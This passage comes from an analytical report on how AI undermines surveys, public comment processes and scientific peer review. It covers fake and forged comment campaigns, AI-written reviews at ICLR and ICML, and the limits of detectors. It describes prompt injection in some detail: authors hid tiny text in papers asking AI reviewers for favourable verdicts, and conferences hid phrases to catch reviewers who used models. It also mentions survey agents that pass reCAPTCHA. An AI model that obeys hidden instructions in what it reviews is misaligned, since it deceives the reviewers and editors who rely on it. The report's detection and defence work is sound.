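The checks mostly flagged different participants. Of the 16 who wrote "hazelnut", only two had low reCAPTCHA scores. A few others gave identical nonsensical answers but passed every check.

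Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared platforms using a survey about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10 percent of responses from Prolific and more than 80 percent from MTurk. They found no sign of AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use it. On MTurk, blocking copy and paste reduced suspected use but lowered data quality. These figures depend on clues such as pasted text, because they had no certain record of who had used AI.

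### What this means for expert surveys

An expert survey that anyone can join through a public link has the same weakness as an open opinion poll, and usually fewer defences. Its organisers see each respondent only once or a few times and have no account history to check. Expert surveys are also small, so each false answer counts for more. If 30 of 40 experts support a statement that needs 75 percent agreement, it passes. Adding one false respondent who disagrees lowers support to 30 of 41, or 73 percent, and the statement fails.

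Inviting panellists by name prevents an AI agent from joining on its own, as long as each invitation works only once and the organisers have verified the identity of the person using it. A genuine expert could still let a model answer.

The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* treats delegating a survey to an AI agent as a different problem from fake accounts, with a different remedy. In its example, a tired store manager starts a survey honestly, reaches an open-ended question and tells an agent to finish. Experts may care less about a small payment, but they are usually busy and a Delphi study takes more work than a short poll, so they may also be tempted to delegate.

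Delegation can distort a result even when nobody intends it to. Westwood gave the agent a published experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike, with no instruction to favour either side. The agent correctly guessed what the researchers expected to find in more than 84 percent of trials. Its answers also fitted that expectation much better than people's did. The difference in support between striking a non-democracy and striking a democracy was 24 points wider than in an earlier study. A model filling in an expert's questionnaire might similarly give the answer that the wording seems to favour. If several experts use the same model, their answers could shift in the same direction, as the forecasts probably did when Schoenegger and colleagues gave people an overconfident assistant.

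Detection is harder when a person shares the work. Zhang and colleagues caught only 67 percent of surveys completed by the commercial agent Atlas with human help, though a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. They acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use AI only for some answers. NORC, an American research organisation, reports that its detector for AI-written answers to open questions has a precision above 99 percent, meaning that almost all the answers it flags are AI-written. Precision does not measure how many AI-written answers the detector misses. A text detector also cannot check numeric ratings.

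*Who Answered This Survey?* recommends making it easier to answer honestly than to delegate, by accepting two or three words or a 15-second voice reply. Such short replies would suit an opinion poll better than a Delphi study, where panelists need enough detail to judge each other's reasons. Delphi organisers could instead ask for the reasons in a live interview. Rilla and colleagues consider supervised sessions the strongest form of verification, but these sessions take much more staff time.

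## Comments on a Southern California air-pollution rule

The organisers of a Delphi panel can interview twenty experts, but an authority that holds a public consultation has to accept comments from anyone. False comments were already a serious problem before language models could write them.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated them and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

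Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 49 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The coalition hired six "lead generators", companies that collect people's details for marketers, and expected them to attract real commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but they invented the comments instead. Fortune (2021) reported that internal documents show the coalition wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Three companies had to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation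 Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

A single college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student wanted to keep the net neutrality rules, so both sides had millions of fake supporters.

Schneier on Security (2021) argued that investigators detected the scheme because it was fairly crude, and that AI was making it possible to produce comments that seem genuine in the same quantities. Someone producing millions of comments without a language model has to repeat the same text or shuffle a few stock phrases, and software can easily group the copies. A language model can write a different letter each time an operator supplies a new name, town, job and household budget, so repetition no longer gives the campaign away.

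Varied letters also look like they took more effort to write. Officials have often treated effort as a sign of how much the sender cares, but Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, worries that AI can reduce that effort to zero. "How do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" he asks in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

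A case at the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, prompted Cabaldon's question. The agency's staff spent nearly two years on two rules to reduce nitrogen oxides, which form smog, from gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30 percent of manufacturers' sales from 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater sold within the targets, and five times as much for sales beyond them. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* gives the agency's estimate that the rules would prevent 2,490 premature deaths. People could still have bought gas appliances, though probably at a higher price.

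Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, organised a campaign against the rules and hired CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer when a Los Angeles Times reporter asked who had paid for the campaign, according to the newspaper's February 2026 investigation, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

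Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, had already described their methods in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said that CiviClick had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates and generated more than 20,000 messages, which would be a response rate of about 4 percent. Most items before the board attract fewer than ten comments. Halfway through the campaign, the agency amended the rules, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. Klink ordered a second round, which brought in three times as many emails as the first. If the total covers both rounds, the first produced roughly 5,000 messages and the second roughly 15,000.

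On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. It then agreed, 7 to 4, to consider less strict options.

### Five replies from 172 people

The agency's staff found some of the emails odd. One thanked its executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several others came from one CiviClick address but carried different people's names. The shared address is weak evidence of forgery, because a platform that forwards real people's emails could produce the same pattern.

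Staff then wrote to 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three knew nothing about it. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that a Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, and all four denied sending anything. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, had supported the rules.

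Three false emails out of five do not establish that 60 percent of the 20,000 were false. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 percent, or from 3,000 to 19,000 false emails. They were not a random sample, because 167 of the 172 people never answered. The false share among the 172 could be anywhere from under 2 percent, if all 167 had sent their emails, to almost 99 percent, if none had.

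It is hard to guess how the missing replies bias the results. People who discover their names on letters they never wrote have a strong reason to complain, while people who clicked a button on a campaign page may not bother to confirm it or may have forgotten, which would make the replies overstate the problem. But an invented person with a dead email address cannot reply, which would make them understate it.

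Sending more of the same emails would be a poor remedy. At that response rate, the agency would have to contact almost 14,000 people to get 400 replies. A random sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about 5 points, but the agency would still know nothing about the people who didn't reply. It would probably learn more by choosing 200 senders at random and trying repeatedly to reach each one by phone and mail. In March 2026, Nastri told the board that the agency was considering a more "aggressive" check.

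In the replies, some people denied sending emails that carried their names. This is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to estimate how many others would say the same.

### Forged names and AI-written text

Critics accused the campaign of using people's names without their consent and of using AI to write the emails. The first accusation is much more serious. Suppose a resident tells a program that the new fee would strain the family budget, then reads the letter it drafts and sends it. That letter expresses the resident's opinion, much like the form letters that campaign groups have offered their supporters for decades. But if a consultant writes a letter without AI and signs it with a stranger's name, the letter is a forgery.

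CiviClick says its platform asks people questions about the issue, such as how a tax increase would affect them, and then uses AI to adapt an email to their answers. The company denies sending any email without consent, and Clevinger has denied using AI to write messages in this campaign. Klink said in a statement that CiviClick had informed residents about the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board.

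Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Takemura that the denial about AI was hard to believe. Clevinger had boasted in the sponsored interview that CiviClick sent personalised messages, while most platforms send standard letters. Either AI or a template with a few blanks for personal details could have produced those messages.

Later accounts often stated the use of AI as a fact. The Los Angeles Times article said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, yet Government Technology reprinted it under a headline about "AI-generated comments". A Sierra Club press release, which CleanTechnica republished as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, called all of the more than 20,000 comments AI-generated. The agency did not conclude that they were, even after its staff examined the emails' language and technical data. The case is therefore better evidence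 that somebody misused people's names than that a language model impersonated them.

The press release accompanied a letter in which 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys to investigate. They wanted to know who had funded the campaign, whose names it had used without consent and whether anyone had broken the law. Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun by 13 March 2026, and prosecutors do not seem to have announced one since. An investigation could answer much of what they asked, because CiviClick should have records of who agreed to send what.

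### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. They knew how unusual the volume was, but the newspaper did not name them or report that any board member had told them the emails influenced the decision. The agency's spokeswoman would not comment on whether the campaign had affected the board. Klink said in the sponsored interview that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", but this is weaker evidence because a consultant has an interest in saying so and the interview was an advertisement for the platform.

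The board also faced other pressure. Klink's own statement mentions opposition from almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. More than 200 people spoke for and against the rules at the meeting.

The board members Floodlight quoted talked about costs, smog and health, and none mentioned the emails. Janet Nguyen, who voted against the rules, argued that they would punish ordinary people by making household appliances more expensive. That was also the campaign's main message, but Nguyen could have heard it from many of the other opponents or reached the same view on her own.

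Two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. Emails could plausibly sway two undecided politicians, particularly as many of the members also hold elected office in their own cities and counties. But to blame the false emails, one would have to show that the genuine ones alone would not have been enough. Even if 95 percent of the emails were false, the board still received about 1,000 genuine ones, when it was used to receiving a handful. Nobody has interviewed the members systematically about what they read and how they weighed it, so the emails' effect on the vote is unknown.

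### Forged emails in the Bay Area

Similar evidence of forgery comes from a campaign around San Francisco. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by a business group called the Bay Area Council, used the platform Speak4 to email board members of the Bay Area Air District about proposed pollution rules. The Bay Area Council's members include Chevron and other oil companies, according to the Sierra Club (2026). Speak4 also advertises its use of AI, but again it is unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails.

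The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had never sent the emails that carried their names. "This was forged," one of them, Anthony Clewis, told the newspaper. Like the South Coast replies, these denials do not show what share of the emails was false.

Two county commissioners in North Carolina found a similar problem when they replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline. The supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Replying to a few constituents is a small version of the South Coast check, and people may be more willing to answer a commissioner than a cybersecurity team.

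The Bay Area emails did not stop the district's best-known heating rule, Rule 9-6 on water heaters. After a board meeting on 13 May 2026, Evergreen Action's *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026) praised the members for moving forward with it. But the district was also proposing amendments to make the rule more flexible. California Apartment Association's *Comments on the Rule 9-6* (2026) welcomed these in August but still opposed the rule. Both groups were campaigning, and neither account shows whether the emails contributed to the proposed amendments.

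### What agencies owe to commenters

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking in the United States, requires an agency to consider public comments but not to do what most commenters want. Courts expect the agency to answer the significant points in the comments and to give reasons for its decision. One letter with new data on emissions may need several pages of reply, while a million letters that only express opposition need very little, whether or not they are forged.

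This greatly limits what an operator can achieve by submitting many comments, at least if officials follow the law closely. It protects a board of local politicians much less. The South Coast district is subject to California law rather than the federal act, and nothing prevents board members from taking 20,000 emails as a sign of what voters want.

Requiring staff to answer the substance of comments does not protect against false evidence, and may make that evidence more effective. Suppose the staff receive 300 emails, purportedly from plumbers, reporting that replacing a gas water heater usually required thousands of dollars of rewiring. They cannot ignore the emails, since the claim might be true and would change the rule's estimated cost. Unlike an argument, whose merit does not depend on who makes it, a report of personal experience is worth something only if the person exists. The AI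 accounts on r/ChangeMyView relied heavily on such reports.

Reading a large number of emails also takes staff time. One person spending a minute on each of 20,000 emails would need more than eight working weeks. When most of them are copies, software can group them and staff can read each version once. If a model has varied every email, staff have to check them all for new points, because an agency that overlooks a significant one may lose in court.

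People who use AI openly and under their own names can create the same burden. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters to the council and speeches for its meetings. Hannah and Paul George, who live in Kent, designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a nearby building into a mosque, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Experts have warned that such tools could bring the planning system to a halt. Identity checks would not reduce this workload, because the residents and their objections are real. But the service also gives residents help that previously only people with time or a lawyer could get.

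### Duplicate filters and identity checks

After the net neutrality affair, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) says the recommendations cover tools such as reCAPTCHA and software that removes duplicates, and encourage agencies to explain which kinds of comment help them most. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports that the Conference also suggested agencies welcome a mass campaign as one comment with many signatures.

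The last suggestion would save the most work and suits honest campaigns whose supporters all want to say the same thing, but it does not stop anyone from forging the signatures. Duplicate filters work against the methods used in 2017 but not against letters that a model writes individually, and Westwood's survey agent got through reCAPTCHA-protected pages.

The South Coast agency is considering a secure portal for comments and a system that would require human verification for every submission. This would stop a program from sending thousands of emails unattended, but a person could still pass the check and comment under someone else's name. To catch forged names, the agency would have to contact the named person before accepting the comment, using an address or telephone number that the campaign had not supplied.

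Stricter checks would also discourage some honest people. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to online commenting, told Planning Magazine that people may stay away if they fear their personal data will leak. Hickler suggested asking only for something small, such as a ZIP code, but an operator with a list of residents would already have their ZIP codes. Nader Afzalan of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed confirming people's identities first and then letting them comment anonymously. That would hide commenters' names from one another, but they would still have to trust the agency with them.

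Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Screening looks like the worst option because it would remove letters from people who used AI to express their own views, including some with disabilities, and let through forgeries that a person wrote. An agency might also have trouble defending its rule in court if it discarded a significant point because of how someone drafted it.

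### The new laws

California responded to the two campaigns with a law that Cabaldon introduced in February 2026 and the governor signed on 30 September. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text. The law excludes AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in several laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. It also forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with what one person would ordinarily do.

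The ban rightly targets the use of a false name rather than AI-written text. The original bill did not include the right to use AI for one's own comments. Committee staff proposed that right along with the ban in June, when two civil liberties groups were objecting that the bill would make it harder for the public to take part without doing much about fraud.

But the new ban applies only to people who use AI. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick did not use AI against the South Coast rules, the ban would not cover a repeat of that campaign, even if every name were forged. Prosecutors would have to rely on other laws. The law also lets agencies check submissions with the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide, but the committee's analysis describes those tools as detecting AI-generated audio, images and video, so they would be little help in checking emails.

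As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would require federal agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could publish one sample of each with the number of people who sent it. A House committee approved an amended version 24 to 19 in July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

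The original bill defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments. Twenty thousand differently worded letters that make the same three complaints might well fit that definition, but an agency would need a way to recognise them. As with the South Coast portal, the human check would not reveal a false name. The bill would also require government auditors to report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and what effect they have, neither of which is currently known.

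### Agencies that use AI to read comments

Federal agencies have begun to use AI to process public comments. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and detect their sentiment. These tools could relieve much of the pressure on staff. A program that groups comments by meaning could also match letters that make the same argument in different words, which older duplicate filters cannot do.

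The legal risk arises because agencies must give reasons for their decisions, and it is generally not possible to see how current AI systems reach their conclusions. The risk seems greatest if a tool screens out comments that staff then never read. If it only suggests a reading order, a mistake wastes time, but staff still read every comment.

Sorting letters by sentiment reduces them to a count of supporters and opponents. The law does not require this count, and it is what a false campaign can most easily change. An official who sees "94 percent opposed" at the top of a summary may find that figure hard to disregard, even knowing that many of the senders may not exist.

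An operator could also write comments designed to influence the AI tool that summarizes them. Ko and colleagues found that longer arguments misled the small models they tested more than shorter ones did, so a long, confident false comment might get more space in an AI summary than it deserves. Agencies could test for this by planting comments of known quality among the real ones, and by having staff read a random sample of the comments the tool ranked lowest.

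## AI-written reviews in scientific peer review

Conferences and journals know who their reviewers are, so using a fake identity to review a paper would be harder than using one to comment on a draft rule. But a real expert can accept an invitation to review a paper and then have a language model write the review, much as a survey respondent can have one answer the questions.

Peer review works like a very small Delphi panel. At large machine-learning conferences, three or more reviewers usually score each paper and explain their scores. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper and can change their scores, and an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers) combines the reviews into a recommendation.

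### Higher scores at ICLR in 2024

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so outsiders can study them. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran all 28,028 reviews from the 2024 conference through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. GPTZero flagged 17.4 percent of them. It also flagged about 1.7 percent of reviews from the years before ChatGPT, so the researchers subtracted that share and estimated that at least 15.8 percent of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. The true figure could be higher because they did not correct for reviews that the detector missed.

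AI-assisted reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same papers, on a scale from 1 to 10. When their scores differed, the AI-assisted review's score was higher 53.4 percent of the time.

To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar subject that had none. Both papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores after leaving out one review from each. ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often. The difference was 4.9 points among borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6. ICLR accepted 73.6 percent of the borderline papers that had only human reviews.

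Comparing scores for the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. People who use AI may be busier, less experienced or more generous than those who don't, and a rushed reviewer who notices few faults might give a high score with or without a model. The detector, GPTZero, may also have been more likely to flag human-written reviews that praised the paper, since "commendable" and "excels" were among the words most strongly associated with a flag.

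The evidence for the borderline-paper result is weak. According to the researchers' sensitivity analysis, the result holds only if both papers in a pair had nearly the same chance of getting the AI-assisted review, between 48 and 52 percent. They also tested seven score ranges, and only the borderline range showed a significant difference. Its p-value of 0.024 would not be significant after a standard correction for seven tests. The pattern is still plausible, because a slightly higher score should matter most near the acceptance line.

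### How common AI-written reviews have become

Pangram, another detection company, estimated that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated and that more than half had some AI involvement. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that sorting reviews into "AI" and "human" is too simple, because many reviewers probably form their own judgment and have a model polish the text.

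The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provides better evidence because its organisers measured AI use in several ways. In 2026, some reviewers were not allowed to use language models at all. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. The organisers hid instructions in the papers for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer had practically no chance of writing both by accident.

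The table combines results from this test, an anonymous survey and a Pangram analysis, all reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The Pangram figures come from reviewers whom the organisers had randomly assigned to one of the two rules.

| Sign of AI use | AI banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Review contained the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
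| Reviewer reported using a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram did not class the review as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The hidden phrases detected only a small part of the AI use that reviewers admitted to. Under the ban, Pangram found far more AI involvement than reviewers reported. Some reviewers may have been unwilling to admit breaking the rule, even anonymously, or Pangram may have misclassified some human reviews. The survey also excluded people whom ICML had already caught. Where the rules allowed some AI use, the survey figure was higher than Pangram's, probably because asking a model to explain a paper leaves no trace in the review.

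### What the conferences did about it

ICML penalised only reviewers who had agreed to the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the hidden phrases exposed 795 reviews by 506 people. The organisers deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. The rejections also penalised any co-authors, whether or not they knew about the reviews.

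False accusations were very unlikely. The organisers put the chance of even one accidental match among all the reviews under the AI ban at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instructions and mentioned them. Missed AI use was a bigger problem. Most models followed the instructions more than 80 percent of the time in tests, but reviewers could avoid detection by rewording the output, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who pasted in a paper and copied out the result.

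ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it. In November 2025, it warned that anyone who posted a very poor review with false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected (ICLR, 2025). The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-written. The chairs then judged the quality of those reviews (ICLR, 2026). A flag alone carried no penalty, which protected reviewers from detector errors and allowed sound AI-assisted reviews to stand. ICLR's account of the process does not include the number of reviewers it penalised.

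NeurIPS, another large conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, converted a paper to a Word document, saw the hidden text and assumed the authors had added it to win a good review. He initially rejected the paper, then withdrew his complaint after finding similar text in a second one, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The organisers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalise the authors, but reviewers who rejected a paper without asking did not get this message. NeurIPS declined to discuss the hidden text in detail, so it is unknown how many reviewers the text caught or how many authors were wrongly blamed.

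### A randomised trial at ICML

ICML's two rules also made an experiment possible. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 to the complete ban and left 15,191 under the permissive rule. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of those under the permissive rule. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6.

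In a second comparison, they randomly assigned about 1,900 willing reviewers to one rule or the other, then compared scores on 940 papers that had reviewers under both rules. The scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Reviews under the permissive rule were slightly longer.

These results seem to contradict those from ICLR, but the trial randomised which rule reviewers were given, not whether they used AI. Many reviewers broke the ban, and some who were allowed to use AI didn't use it. By Pangram's figures, the permissive rule increased the share of reviews with signs of AI by only about 13 percentage points. Any effect of AI on the scores would therefore appear in the comparison at about an eighth of its real size.

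The 0.14 points found at ICLR would be about 0.08 on ICML's shorter scale, and an eighth of that is 0.01, far too small to detect in this comparison. The survey suggests a much larger difference in AI use, 69 percentage points, but even that would produce an expected score difference of only about 0.05, which is inside the confidence interval. The trial is good evidence that allowing limited help made little difference to decisions at ICML. It is much weaker evidence about how scores change when a model does the whole review.

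Kim and colleagues summarise an earlier randomised study by Thakkar and colleagues, which used AI to give reviewers at ICLR 2025 feedback on their reviews. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27 percent revised their reviews. Judges who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. This suggests that AI can improve the reasons reviewers give a chair without replacing the reviewers.

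### When several reviewers use the same model

Agreement among reviewers, as among Delphi panelists, is much weaker evidence if they used the same model. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared the ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated with all the others. The AI-generated reviews of different papers were slightly more similar to one another, with an average similarity of 0.486 against 0.467 for the other reviews, where 1 means identical.

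The differences were larger when the researchers had AI agents review 60 of the papers from scratch. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for two of the conference's own reviews. The agents also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for those based on GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for those based on Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores.

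A reviewer who adopted such a score would raise their rating by much more than the 0.14 points found in 2024. Reviewers had different models then, but the small gap suggests that most AI users at that conference still chose their own scores or adjusted the model's. If more reviewers accept a model's score, they will share its errors, even if nobody intends this. The users of Schoenegger and colleagues' overconfident assistant probably shared its errors too.

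Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviews predicted ICLR's decisions less well than human reviews did. On papers with both kinds of review, the average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average AI score. The comparison favours the human reviews, because most papers had more of them to average. ICLR had told area chairs which reviews its detectors flagged, so the chairs may have given those reviews less weight.

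A low correlation between a model's scores and human scores may mean that the human reviewers are wrong. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also describe how another conference, AAAI-26, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Labelling solves much of the problem of shared errors, because the chair knows which review comes from a model and can count it once. If a paper received three undisclosed AI reviews, the chair would see them as three separate opinions.

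### Saving time and pushing a result

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reviewers who wanted help with their work. ICML reviewers who admitted to questionable uses of AI often blamed their workload or unclear rules, and Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging anyone's intentions. A model can still influence such a reviewer. One said in the survey that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

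Someone who wants to get a rival's paper rejected has already decided on the score and needs a model only to supply convincing reasons for it. When asked about inappropriate uses they had experienced, seen or heard of, some people in the ICML survey mentioned the use of a model to justify a recommendation already made. Kim and colleagues do not report how many did, and none of the studies measures how such reviews affect decisions.

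One determined reviewer could have a much larger effect than the accidental one. Suppose four reviewers give a paper 6, 6, 5 and 5, for an average of 5.5. If one of the sixes rises by 0.14 points, the average rises by less than 0.04. If a hostile reviewer gives a 3 in place of that 6, the average falls to 4.75. A chair does not have to follow the average and may question a lone low score, but a low score is harder to dismiss when it comes with detailed, plausible objections.

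ICLR faced deliberate attempts to change scores in its 2026 round, though it did not report any role for AI in them. Somebody exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of collusion, threats and harassment followed, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers restored every score to its value before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and gave the papers to new area chairs.

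This also discarded any honest changes of mind, which the new chairs had to infer from the discussion. But it shows that organisers can undo much of the influence participants have on one another if they keep the earlier answers. After discovering a false panelist, the organisers of a Delphi study could likewise go back to the ratings experts gave before seeing any feedback.

### Hidden text from authors

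The clearest cases of deliberate manipulation involve authors rather than reviewers. In 2025 researchers and journalists drew attention to scientific papers containing hidden text that told AI reviewers to be favourable. The trick works only if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model, so it lets an author exploit a reviewer who wants to save time. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to a social media post and a research paper from late 2024, both intended to expose the weakness rather than exploit it.

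Most conferences now forbid such text and reject papers that contain it. Journals have also acted after publication. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes an instruction that Nick Brown, who looks for research misconduct, found in a preprint (an early version of a paper posted online) by searching the file for the word "ignore". The text was inside a figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph, and asked for a balanced but ultimately favourable review. The version published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* did not contain the text, but the publisher still retracted the paper.

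We do not know whether hidden text has ever changed a decision to accept a paper. ICML's experience suggests that models will often follow such instructions, since most of the models tested usually included the organisers' phrases. However, a model might be more likely to refuse to change its verdict, because that is a bigger request than adding a harmless phrase.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, and had it rewrite the paper without human oversight. Although the rewriting was meant to change only the style, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Software that searches for hidden instructions would not detect this, because the rewritten paper contains none. Authors can openly acknowledge that AI helped with the writing, and Baumann and colleagues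 point out that no current conference policy forbids such rewriting.

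## Detecting covert participants and checking identity

ICML's organisers could hide phrases in the papers because they supplied what the reviewers read. Most organisers have to rely on participants' answers, the reasons they give and some record of when each account was active. Reading these carefully is not enough, since people in the small-group experiments could barely tell an AI teammate from a human one.

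Software can help detect covert participants in three ways. A text classifier estimates whether a model wrote a passage, and needs the passage to be fairly long. Coordination analysis looks for accounts that post at the same times, share the same links or make the same points, and needs a long history from each account. A consensus check tests whether people agree more than independent people plausibly would, and needs a good estimate of how honest participants would have answered.

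### Judging one passage

The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, all written before 2022. Three leading models also wrote passages, either from a short prompt or after reading five samples of one author's work and being told to imitate its style.

| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
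|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI writing missed, short prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI writing missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI writing missed, imitating a scientist | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The last row is the closest to an expert panel, because an operator who invents a specialist can easily give the model real papers to imitate. The zeros in the first row are impressive, but no false flags in 495 passages is still compatible with a true false-flag rate of about 0.6 percent.

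Many rationales are much shorter than 500 words. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why this matters for detectors that give each token (a word or part of a word) a score and average the scores. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so more human passages cross the threshold by chance. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 1 percent of human passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. If the average score of human writing does not change with length, the rate at *n* tokens is

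false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n/200))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The rate rises to 5 percent at 100 tokens, 12 percent at 50 and 30 percent at 10.

Binoculars, a freely available detector, behaved similarly. A threshold meant to flag 5 percent of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 29 percent at 10 tokens. Another detector flagged only 1 percent, because its average score for human writing was lower in short passages. Setting a separate threshold for each length corrected the false flag rates, but short passages still contained too little evidence for reliable detection. With these thresholds, Binoculars, the best of the three detectors tested, caught 59 percent of AI passages at 200 tokens and 11 percent at 10. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return no verdict when it has too little text.

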